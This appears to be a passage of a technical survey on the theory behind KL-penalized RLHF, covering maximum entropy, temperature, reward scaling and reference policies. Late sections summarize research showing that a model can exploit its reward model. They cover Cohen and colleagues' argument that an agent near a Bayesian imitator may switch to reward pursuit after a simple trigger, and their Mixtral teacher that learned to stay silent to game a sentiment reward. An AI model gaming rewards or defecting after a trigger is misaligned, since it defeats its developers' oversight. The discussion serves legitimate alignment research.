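This is just the Gibbs formula written as a ratio. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay derive a similar form from two weaker axioms. The first is that the odds between two actions stay the same if only the consequences of other actions change. The second is that if two actions lead to the same consequence, the odds between them don't depend on what that consequence is. If the chooser sometimes takes at least three of the actions, these axioms hold exactly when each action's probability is proportional to its own fixed weight times exp(v), where v depends only on that action's consequence.

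In fine-tuning, the second axiom means that two equally rewarded responses keep their original relative odds, whether both are excellent or both are poor. However, the theorem does not determine v, since any positive number can be written as an exponential. Showing that v is the given reward divided by β still requires Pitis's condition that only reward differences matter.

A KL penalty does not create an option premium. Penalized reward cannot exceed expected reward, because the penalty is never negative. In the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, reference probabilities of .7, .2 and .1, and β = 1.03, the best penalized reward is .675. Removing the worst response and renormalizing the reference raises it to 1.45, whereas removing an option under an entropy bonus always lowers the value. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty therefore treats departures from the original model as harmful,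 and anyone defending it has to explain what the harm is.

### Paying to change one's mind

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) offers one explanation, starting from the premise that any agent is a physical system and that changing its state takes work. A piston that squeezes a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box does work proportional to −log p. Setting a coin, a door or a train to a particular position also fixes information, but the work required per unit of information differs.

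They turn this into axioms for the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the conditional probability p of what remains, reaching a less probable state costs more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Since probabilities multiply over successive steps, the cost must be −β log p. The average extra cost of moving from habitual behavior π_ref to new behavior π is then β KL(π‖π_ref), and an agent that maximizes utility minus this cost follows the Gibbs policy.

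Language models probably do not incur a cost of this kind. Fine-tuning that only adjusts a network's weights does not change the computation per token, however far the policy moves. Training is a one-time expense that depends on the number of examples and updates, not directly on the final divergence.

Ortega and Braun also connect the temperature with search. They note that optimizing under limited resources leads to a regress, since accounting for the resources that thinking uses is a harder problem than the original one. Their solution is a chooser that draws options at random, remembers the best so far and stops when its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. In their illustration, with ten possible values and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws.

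This kind of search does not generally produce a Gibbs policy with the given rewards. Drawing five responses from the reference policy above and keeping the best gives the worst, middle and best responses probabilities of .17, .42 and .41. The Gibbs policy with the same average reward, 1.24, gives them probabilities of .25, .26 and .49. Ortega and Braun prove that the two distributions approach each other as the number of draws rises and the temperature falls, but they would have to agree in that limit because both concentrate on the best option.

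### Paying to learn the options' values

Matějka and McKay study a chooser who doesn't know the payoffs but can investigate them. A firm that is hiring, for example, can decide how long to interview each candidate and what to ask. The cost is λ times the expected reduction in the entropy of the firm's beliefs about the payoffs, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes/no questions it would need. Under the best strategy, the probability of choosing option i when the true payoffs are v is

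P(i|v) = P⁰(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ P⁰(j) exp(v(j)/λ).

P⁰(i) is the probability of choosing option i, averaged over all the payoffs the firm considers possible. It corresponds to the reference policy π_ref, but the optimization determines P⁰, whereas a developer has π_ref before training starts. If the options look alike beforehand, P⁰ is uniform. With λ = 0.5 and two such candidates, one worth 1 and the other 0, the firm hires the better one 88% of the time.

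The firm doesn't violate Independence. After the interviews, it hires the candidate with the highest expected payoff, without randomizing. It errs 12% of the time because more thorough interviews weren't worth conducting. If information were free, it would choose the best candidate every time.

P⁰ also changes with the available options, sometimes in ways that a fixed reference policy can't reproduce. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and a second action gives 1 in a rare state and nothing otherwise. If the state is rare enough, the chooser takes the safe action without investigating. Adding a third action with a large gain in the common state and an equally large loss in the rare one makes it worthwhile to find out which state holds. A chooser who finds signs of the rare state may then take the second action, so the new option has made an existing one more likely. Under a Gibbs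 policy whose π_ref keeps the old options in their original proportions, an added option can only make the others less likely.

For an assistant, this account would justify a policy that looks random to someone who knows the right answers. Suppose the assistant believes one answer has a 70% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance. If its only aim is to be right, it should give the first answer every time, or check further if that takes little enough effort. The Gibbs target, by contrast, gives worse responses positive probability even when their rewards are known exactly.

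### Models of people and standards for assistants

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use the maximum entropy principle itself in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They want robots to infer what people value from actions such as comparing two routes, correcting a robot's arm or switching the robot off. This requires a model of how reliably people choose what they want. They assume that a person's expected reward falls short of the best possible by some amount ε, and they take the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies this constraint, so as not to assume anything else. The result is a Gibbs distribution with a uniform reference, and a larger ε means a higher temperature.

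This uses Jaynes's rule for its original purpose. The robot doesn't control the person's behavior, and the probabilities represent what the robot's designers don't know about that behavior.

Jeon and colleagues call the model satisficing, after Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option. But their constraint applies only to the average reward. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and ε = 1, maximum entropy gives each option a probability of one third, but someone who accepts anything worth at least 1 would never take the option worth 0.

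A developer who used this derivation to design an assistant would choose ε rather than estimate it. In the model, ε measures human error, and there is no reason to want an assistant to make errors of a set size. Ortega and Braun claim that their theory is prescriptive as well as descriptive, but it prescribes the best behavior for an agent that actually faces their information cost. The prescription therefore applies to an assistant only if the assistant faces that cost.

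A change that makes a model a better description of people can make it a worse standard for an assistant. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses Ortega and Braun's theory to support a Gibbs model of people, then adds the habit of planning with familiar routines. Someone crossing a city, for example, may consider walking or taking a taxi but never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. An algorithm that ignored this habit might conclude that the person likes sitting in taxis. Adding the habit made the model much better at predicting people's goals in a game of navigating through Wikipedia, but making an assistant overlook options like the bicycle would not improve it.

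*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) lists further systematic errors that random noise does not capture, such as loss aversion and sensitivity to question wording. It calls for richer models of people for inferring values, and treats the standard AI systems should meet as a separate issue. A Gibbs model of a limited chooser is the right target when the task is to imitate such a chooser, for example when simulating customers to test a shop's website.

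Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject expected utility maximization as a requirement of rationality, which would weaken the objection to randomizing. They propose instead that an assistant should meet the normative standards appropriate to its role. Such standards could allow an assistant to vary its answers when several are equally good, but it is harder to think of a role that would require it to give a known bad answer with a fixed probability.

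## Where the reward constraint and the temperature come from

How often a Gibbs policy gives a known bad answer depends on β, or on the required average reward that determines β. Jaynes's principle takes its constraints as known and does not specify how to obtain them.

### From an observed average to a constraint

In the die problem, the evidence is that past tosses averaged 4.5, whereas the constraint is that the expected number of spots on the next toss is 4.5. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) uses the term "constraint rule" for a procedure that derives a constraint from data. The usual rule equates the expectation with the observed average. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and examines several alternatives, which can lead to very different probabilities. He adds that the dispute over whether maximum entropy conflicts with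 conditioning also depends on which rule is chosen.

Someone who has the individual tosses must first decide which statistic to use, as a commenter points out in the online discussion *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*. Suppose 100 tosses average 4.5 and 20 of them landed on one or two. Constraining the average gives a six a probability of .347. Constraining the share of ones and twos gives each of those faces .10 and each of the other four, including the six, .20. *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) considers the median of a small sample as another candidate. *The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) objects, much as Seidenfeld did, that using only the average of ten measurements violates the principle's requirement to use all the available information.

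The reasoner must also decide how closely the expectation has to match the data. In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Cheeseman and Stutz treat a value estimated from a finite sample as uncertain, whereas Jaynes treated it as exact.

### Caticha's reply

Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, accepts that equating sample averages with expected values can mislead, but he blames the people who do it, not maximum entropy. He argues that sample averages are data and expected values are not. In *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, he had already assigned sample averages to Bayes' theorem and expected values to maximum entropy. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) holds that a general method must accept both direct observations from a sample and constraints on expectations.

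On Caticha's account, the reasoner needs to know that a quantity is relevant to the problem, but not its value. A physicist knows that the expected energy is the relevant quantity for a gas in thermal equilibrium, usually without knowing its value. Maximizing entropy then gives the exponential form with λ left free, and the physicist measures λ with a thermometer or estimates it from other data.

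If the reasoner knows that f is relevant and has n observations of it with average f̄, the most probable value of λ is the one for which

E[f] = f̄ + (1/n) d log p(λ)/dλ,

where p(λ) is the prior for λ. The last term is the correction that the usual rule omits. Take a die and a prior that favours fairness, say a normal distribution for λ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Four tosses that average 4.5 then give an expected value of about 4.24, and 400 tosses give 4.496. Caticha calls Jaynes's conclusion that one may always equate the two "doubly wrong", since f must be relevant and the correction must be negligible.

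If someone knows an expected value but not whether it is relevant, Caticha would still impose it as a constraint, with no guarantee of good predictions. If they know neither the value nor its relevance, he would impose nothing. This is a fair defence of the method, but the reasoner needs knowledge that the method can't supply, which for gases comes from physics.

### What a developer knows

None of these cases fits fine-tuning well. The reward model scores each response, but nobody has observed the new policy's average reward, because the policy doesn't exist yet. β also has no value until the developer picks one, unlike the temperature of the gas, which existed before anyone measured it. A developer could score the answers of human support staff, for example, and require the model to match their average. But a developer who wanted good answers rather than an imitation of the staff would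 have no reason to stop at that average.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes β as "a chosen hyperparameter defining the objective". This matches common practice, in which developers try several values and keep the one that works best. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the aim as changing the policy enough to improve its behavior, but not so much that training optimizes the reward where it is unreliable.

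*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the procedure. Training stalled when β was large, and the policy collapsed when β was very small. The best value for the paper's arithmetic task was 0.001. If a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, the exact Gibbs policy at that temperature multiplies the odds of success by exp(1000), or about 10^434. Wherever π_ref has any realistic chance of success, this target is indistinguishable from π_ref conditioned on success, and so is the target for β = 0.01. The tuning therefore selected 0.001 because the training algorithm behaved well at that value, not because of the target policy it defines.

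Theory has replaced some of this trial and error, though for a different hyperparameter. A few extreme log ratios can make the sampled estimate of the KL divergence very noisy, so developers may clip them at a threshold. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the number of samples to derive what fraction of the log ratios to clip. The rule takes β as given and clips a smaller fraction as the number of samples increases.

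### Reward has no natural unit

Multiplying both β and every reward by 10 leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged, because only the ratio r(y)/β enters the exponent. We therefore can't interpret a team's choice of β = 0.1 without knowing the scale of its rewards.

Pitis's axioms leave β open. Shore and Johnson's axioms determine β only through the reward constraint, so β is only as well justified as that constraint.

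Two of the earlier arguments could in principle determine the temperature β. Under the adversarial reading, β determines how large an error in the reward the guarantee covers, so a developer who knew the size of those errors could calculate β. Under the Bayesian reading, β is 1 if the reward is the log probability of a real event. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a reward, using the log probability that a response is good, meaning that a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. However, the paper also adds an adjustable exponent to the likelihood, which makes β a free parameter again, and tries several values of it in its experiments.

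### What agreement among annotators measures

A reward model trained on comparisons has a scale, since under the Bradley–Terry model the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. But that scale measures how consistently raters agree, which is a poor guide to how much the difference between the responses matters.

Suppose that 99% of raters prefer a correctly spelled answer to one with an obvious spelling mistake, but only 60% prefer a correct drug dose to a dangerous one, because most of them don't know the right dose and have to guess. The reward difference is log 99 ≈ 4.60 for the spelling and log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for the dose. If π_ref is equally likely to give either answer in each pair, the Gibbs policy with β = 1 misspells the word in 1% of responses and gives the dangerous dose in 40%. To reduce the dangerous doses to 1%, the developer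 would have to lower β to 0.088, which would also raise the odds of correct spelling above 10^22 to 1.

Adding raters would make the estimate of the 60% more precise but wouldn't change the 60% itself. The reward model would also be the same whether every rater was slightly inclined toward the correct dose or a knowledgeable fifth were sure of it and the rest tossed a coin. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the scale of utility comes from choices between risks. A developer could ask raters what chance of a dangerous dose they would accept in exchange for perfect spelling, but ordinary comparisons between two finished responses don't include that kind of question.

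### The same ranking with a different policy

Applying an increasing function to the reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so a policy that always gave the best response would stay the same, but the Gibbs policy can change. The table uses the earlier reference probabilities of .7, .2 and .1 and keeps β at 1.03.

| Rewards | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
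| 0, 1, 2 | .363 | .274 | .363 |
| 0, 1, 4 | .114 | .086 | .799 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | .262 | .476 | .262 |

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the corresponding point about learned rewards, which can identify the best response and still produce the wrong distribution at a positive temperature. Evaluating only the top-ranked response would not reveal this error.

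Wang and colleagues argue that the raw Bradley–Terry reward is the wrong choice among these functions. In their example, raters prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the raw reward makes the Gibbs policy favour the second by an extra factor of 10. But a person would see little difference between two such good responses, and the reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. Using the log probability of being preferred as the reward reduces the factor to 1.01.

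Their transformation also changes how rewards add up. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw rewards have the same sum, so the policy weights them equally. The transformed rewards favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. If the two judgments are independent, this is the ratio of the responses' chances of being good on both counts. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model for both properties with a range of KL penalties, the transformed rewards gave better results at every level of divergence, according to a separate evaluator model.

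This is good evidence for their reward over the raw one, but the resulting policy still depends on the threshold for a good response. For harmlessness, they compared responses with a canned refusal. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of rewards among 64 responses from the starting model.

*InfAlign* (2024) avoids dependence on the raw scores by replacing each reward with its percentile among π_ref's responses to the same prompt. Rescoring that preserves the ranking then leaves the percentiles, and therefore the policy, unchanged. But the percentile is one of many increasing functions of the reward, and its square would preserve the ranking equally well.

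### One temperature or many

The calculations so far assume a single fixed prompt. A real model answers many prompts, and a developer can require either a certain average reward over all of them or a certain reward on each.

Suppose two prompts, one hard and one easy, are equally common. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The reference policy succeeds on the hard prompt 20% of the time and on the easy one 80% of the time. The developer wants a success rate of at least 80%.

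| Requirement | Success on hard prompt | Success on easy prompt | β on hard prompt | β on easy prompt | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | .20 | .80 | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |
| 80% on average | .63 | .97 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 80% on each prompt | .80 | .80 | 0.36 | Infinite | 0.42 |

The average requirement has one multiplier, so it gives one β for all prompts. It departs less from the reference policy because it improves reward where doing so adds the least KL divergence. As a result, people who ask hard prompts get worse answers. If those people mostly write in a language the model handles badly, the policy meets the average by giving them a 63% success rate and others 97%. Standard fine-tuning with a fixed β corresponds to an average requirement, even if the developer never considered one.

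Requiring a minimum expected reward on every prompt makes sense only if rewards are comparable across prompts. Correctness is comparable, but a reward learned from comparisons is not because, as Wang and colleagues note, adding any amount C(x) to the rewards of all responses to prompt x leaves every predicted preference unchanged. This doesn't matter in ordinary RLHF, where β is fixed and C(x) cancels out of the Gibbs policy. But "an expected reward of at least 1 on every prompt" has no definite meaning until someone fixes C(x), for instance by giving a chosen reference response to each prompt a reward of zero.

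The developer could instead require the same improvement over π_ref on every prompt, since C(x) cancels when the two policies' average rewards are subtracted. The policy would then have to improve as much where π_ref's responses were already excellent as where they were bad. Percentile rewards have a similar effect. With very many possible responses, the percentiles of π_ref's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt. A β of 0.2 therefore raises the average percentile from .50 to .81 on every prompt, with a divergence of 0.65 nats from π_ref, even where all the responses are about equally good.

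*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies β more finely still, adapting it to each pair of responses in the training data. The method checks whether the policy would distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly with a slightly lower or higher β, and adjusts β accordingly. The paper calls this criterion a proxy. If two pairs for the same prompt end up with different values of β, training no longer aims at a Gibbs policy with a single temperature.

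### Requirements stated in advance

Some developers do start with a target value. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) set a target average for one or more features of the text, for example requiring that half of all generated biographies be about women. They then look for the distribution that meets the requirement while staying as close as possible to the original model, GPT-2, and present this as a generalization of Jaynes's maximum entropy principle.

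To find λ, the method draws a large sample from the original model, weights each text by exp(λφ), where φ is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and adjusts λ until the weighted share of biographies about women is close to one half. A second stage trains a new model to approximate the resulting distribution. GPT-2's biographies were about women 7.4% of the time, so the exact solution multiplies the weight of each such biography by 12.5 without changing their probabilities relative to one another. The trained model reached 35.6%, which corresponds to a factor of about 7. We can measure this difference between the target and the trained policy because the developers had stated what they wanted.

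Requirements can also be absolute. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) gives the example of biographies that must all be about scientists, half of them women. Excluding every biography that isn't about a scientist takes an infinite multiplier. The requirement that half be about women needs only a finite one, chosen to fit the share of women among the scientists.

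A share of one half has a meaning that an average reward of 1 lacks, because a share can't be rescaled. Setting that share is still a decision about what the model should write, not an observation of what it does write.

In constrained RLHF, the constraint determines how strongly safety counts, but β remains a free choice. Wachi and colleagues require an average safety score of at least b. They describe an earlier method, Safe RLHF, that sets this threshold at zero and adjusts the multiplier during training. A threshold of zero requires a safety score with a meaningful zero, which can come from labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe, but not from comparisons alone. Because the constraint applies to the average over all prompts, very high scores on harmless questions can offset harmful answers to others.

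### A budget for divergence

Developers can also fix how far the policy may move from π_ref and let that determine β. With an adaptive KL target, the training code measures the divergence during training, raising β when it is above the target and lowering β when it is below. The ideal result is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose divergence does not exceed the target, which is again a Gibbs policy.

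A budget solves the problem of units. In the example with three responses, a budget of 0.316 nats leads to β = 1.03. If every reward were ten times as large, β would be 10.3 and the policy would be the same. Other rescorings can still change the policy. With rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the same budget gives the three responses probabilities of .415, .190 and .395 instead of .363, .274 and .363. If the budget applies to the average over prompts, all prompts share one β.

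A budget in nats is also easier to interpret than a temperature. If one in a hundred of π_ref's responses has some property, a policy whose responses all have it must be at least log 100, or about 4.6, nats from π_ref. A developer can therefore work out what a budget permits before training starts. Whether the policy should move that far depends on how much the developer trusts the reward and how good π_ref is.

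## The choice of reference policy

The reference determines where a policy starts, and a temperature or a KL budget limits how far it may move from there. In Jaynes's theory the reference represents ignorance, whereas π_ref is the product of extensive training.

### Jaynes's invariant measure

A uniform reference seems natural for a die because nothing distinguishes the six faces before we have any evidence. A continuous quantity has no such obvious reference. Suppose we know only that a robot moves at between 0 and 1 metre per second. Maximizing −∫ p log p over speeds gives a uniform distribution, so the speed is below half a metre per second with probability 1/2. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, and maximizing the same expression over energies makes the energy uniform instead. That probability is then 1/4, although our information is the same.

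Jaynes traced the problem to the integral, which Claude Shannon had simply substituted for the sum in the discrete formula. Jaynes started from a list of discrete points and let them become denser. If their density approaches m(x), the entropy becomes, apart from a term that does not depend on p,

H(p) = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx.

This is minus the KL divergence from m, so using speeds or energies now gives the same answer, provided that m is transformed along with p. If the only constraint is that probabilities sum to 1, and m can be normalized, the maximum is m. The invariant measure m is therefore what the reasoner should believe before learning any other constraint, and it has to be chosen by some method other than maximizing entropy.

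In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) proposed finding m from the symmetries of a problem, so that the result would not depend on the reasoner's personality. He reasoned that two problems with the same prior information should get the same prior probabilities. For example, someone who knows nothing about a length, not even its unit, faces the same problem in metres as in feet. So m must keep its form when every length is multiplied by a constant. This makes m proportional to 1/x for a length x, which gives lengths from 1 to 10 the same weight as lengths from 10 to 100.

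Grünwald also allows a known prior distribution to serve as the reference measure. Without a prior or a natural way of counting outcomes, only the uniform measure remains, and he considers that case by far the most problematic. A KL penalty gives π_ref the role of the prior.

### What π_ref contains

A prior should contain whatever the reasoner knows, and much of the information in π_ref is indispensable, such as grammar, facts and what an answer to a question looks like. But π_ref also contains habits that nobody endorsed. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, 7.4% of GPT-2's biographies were about women. Suppose that a developer rewards only accuracy and grammar, and that biographies of women and men have the same distribution of scores. The Gibbs policy then keeps the share at 7.4% at every temperature, because weighting by exp(r/β) multiplies the total probability of each group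 by the same factor. Two developers with the same reward and the same aims will get different policies if they start from different models.

The Gibbs policy gives zero probability to anything π_ref excludes. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very low one can have nearly the same effect. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) treats planning as finding a path through a graph, with a reward of 1 for a valid path. At a stable point of training with a KL penalty, each next step has either zero probability or a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(p/β), where p is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path. That factor is at most exp(1/β). If β is 0.2 and π_ref takes the only valid step once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model takes it at most 13% of the time.

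In their experiments with a small transformer, training without the penalty reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. The penalty preserved more varied paths but capped accuracy. They suggest this explains conflicting findings about KL penalties, which help when the original model is capable and hinder when it is weak.

### Matching people's preferences

A uniform reference would remove π_ref's biases from the target. Xiao, Li and colleagues make the strongest case for one in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They want a policy's response probabilities to match people's preference probabilities. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, those probabilities are exp(r(y))/Σ exp(r(y′)). This is the Gibbs policy with a uniform reference and β = 1.

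They also prove that no other penalty of the same general kind will do. Add an unspecified term R(π(y)) to each response's reward. At the optimum, for some constant μ,

r(y) + R(π) + πR′(π) = μ.

If the policy matches the preferences, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating with respect to π gives

πR″(π) + 2R′(π) = −1/π.

The left side is the second derivative of πR(π), so integrating twice gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The last two terms contribute the same total for every policy. The average of the remaining term, −log π, is the entropy, which therefore has a coefficient of exactly 1. Unlike most arguments for the Gibbs form, this one determines the temperature, because the rewards are already in units of log odds.

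A KL penalty with β = 1 instead multiplies people's odds by π_ref's odds. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. If π_ref recommends apples 79% of the time, the trained model recommends them 90% of the time. If π_ref recommends them 1% of the time, the trained model does so 2.3% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse and stress that it happens even when the reward model is perfect. For random pairs of responses from two language models, they found that π_ref usually favoured one response overwhelmingly, while the reward model's preferences were more even.

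Matching preferences is not always desirable. If each user wants one recommendation and the assistant cannot tell who prefers what, always recommending apples satisfies 70% of users, while recommending them 70% of the time satisfies only .7² + .3², or 58%. A matching policy would also recommend the dangerous drug dose from the earlier example as often as raters preferred it. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts that depend on opinion and have no single correct answer.

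Matching makes more sense when the model stands in for a population. Their example is a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that imitates one customer at a time should reproduce that split. An assistant advising the chain could instead report the percentages in a single answer.

### Nonsense under a uniform reference

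The pure entropy version failed in practice. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Its perplexity was 2,344 with the entropy term and about 7 with a KL penalty, and the entropy-trained model no longer wrote natural-sounding text. The gap was much smaller on the larger Llama-2-7B, where perplexity was 7.15 with the entropy term and 5.48 with the KL penalty.

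This failure is unsurprising given the number of possible strings. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. If about 100 of them would be sensible at each position, nonsense strings of 100 tokens outnumber sensible ones by a factor of about 503^100. With β = 1, sensible responses would need a reward about 622 higher than nonsense to receive half the total probability. Reward models that score responses in log odds do not produce differences of that size, and raters have seldom compared random strings.

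Xiao and colleagues use π_ref to decide which responses are meaningful. They apply the entropy term to responses whose probability under π_ref exceeds a threshold, and a KL penalty to the rest. This brought the trained models' preferences between pairs of responses closer to the reward model's than standard RLHF did. At β = 1, the average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's responses also became more than twice as long. The method removes π_ref's preferences among the meaningful responses, but it still depends on π_ref to identify them.

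### An entropy bonus against a KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the two reference policies by fine-tuning Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset for summarizing forum posts. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. One set of runs used a KL penalty toward the starting model, and the other used an entropy bonus divided by summary length, because a model could otherwise increase the bonus by writing longer summaries.

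At the learning rate that worked for the KL penalty, every entropy run overoptimized, meaning the model exploited the reward model and its summaries got worse. A learning rate ten times lower gave stable training for the 1B and 6.9B models. The 1B model improved on its starting point, but did equally well with an entropy coefficient of zero. The 2.8B model overoptimized with all six entropy coefficients, even at a learning rate twenty times lower, and never beat its starting point. Tighter limits on the size of each update did not prevent this.

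Çağatan and Akgün also trained the models with an entropy penalty instead of a bonus, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The 1B model trained stably at the original learning rate with two of the coefficients, and with one of them its win rate was competitive with the KL-penalized model's. This suggests that the entropy bonus contributed to the failure. For the 2.8B model, however, no penalty coefficient gave stable improvement, so penalizing entropy is not a reliable substitute for a reference policy.

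They attribute the difference to the direction in which each term pulls the policy. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts away from π_ref and pushes it back. The entropy bonus grows as the policy's responses become less probable, regardless of where the policy has drifted. The bonus does pull toward a Gibbs policy, but because the reference is uniform, that target may be far from the starting model.

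The entropy bonus was also weaker than the KL penalty, which could explain part of the contrast. The bonus was divided by length, so its coefficient of 0.5 is equivalent to a temperature of about 0.01 for a summary of 50 tokens, whereas the KL penalty had a β of 0.05 and was not divided by length. But a stronger bonus brings back the problem of nonsense. With 100 sensible tokens at each position, as before, and a temperature of 0.05, sensible summaries of 50 tokens would need a reward advantage of about 15 to receive half the probability.

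Çağatan and Akgün tested one task and one family of models, with only one random seed per configuration. They acknowledge that the middle-sized model may have been the least stable by chance, and that their explanation rests on correlations. Still, the failures were large and occurred in many configurations, which is fair evidence that an entropy bonus alone is a poor safeguard in this kind of training.

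Omitting the reference policy causes fewer problems in offline training, where the model learns from a fixed set of responses instead of generating new ones. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) is an offline method that needs no reference model and often performs well. Çağatan and Akgün derive its core from the entropy objective in the same way that DPO is derived from the KL objective, with log π(y) in place of log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. SimPO also divides each log probability by the response's length and requires the preferred response to score higher by a fixed margin, but neither addition follows from maximum entropy.

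They suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin partly replace the reference policy in preventing overoptimization. In DPO, π_ref enters through the log ratio of its probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. During a DPO run on the 1B model, the average of this ratio stayed within a narrow range, so a constant margin could roughly replace it. But at DPO's usual learning rate, SimPO overoptimized with every margin they tried, and it worked well only at a lower rate.

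### An imitator in an unfamiliar situation

These results favour π_ref over a uniform reference, but staying close to π_ref is only as safe as π_ref is. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference that imitates people whom the developer trusts. Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small. *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, for example, bounds this divergence. The fine-tuning penalty keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small, but neither the training nor the penalty limits KL(policy‖people).

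Suppose the trusted people never take some action, but the imitator takes it once in 1,000 occasions because its data could not rule the action out. The imitator still closely approximates the people, and a policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it. But that policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

The main theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives prior weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on simpler ones. We can alter any such hypothesis so that people behave as before until some event first happens, then pursue the agent's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the alteration adds only a small number of bits, Δ, to the hypothesis. Each bit halves the prior weight, so the altered hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times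 the weight of the original.

Until the event occurs, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change that ratio. When it occurs, the imitator must assign the switch a probability of roughly 2^−Δ. Making the switch adds about Δ bits of divergence once, after which the agent can pursue reward for the rest of its life. If Δ is 20, the added divergence is about 14 nats. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

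No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so they tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and they trained an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral was also the reference policy. They capped the agent's KL divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, instead of applying a penalty.

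With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the sentiment model scored this as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once the transcript contained several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

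A budget of 10 nats allows every conversation to have a property that appears in only about one in 22,000 conversations generated by π_ref. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student who says "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent's behaviour was probably further from that of people than from Mixtral's. Under the same total budget, silence was as frequent or more frequent in longer conversations, although the divergence per token was lower. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is low. The experiment does not confirm the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

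Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference instead. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people would. A policy close to the imitator is then guaranteed to be at least as close to people. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator for language models, and Cohen and colleagues would not rely on a collection of ordinary models to approximate one where a catastrophe is possible.

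### A reference that is too narrow

In robotics, an imitator can have the opposite fault and rule out too many actions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied reference policies that draw each action from a bell curve. A neural network learns the curve's mean and spread from an expert. The spread collapsed toward zero in states far from the demonstrations, where it should have been wide because the network had seen no data.

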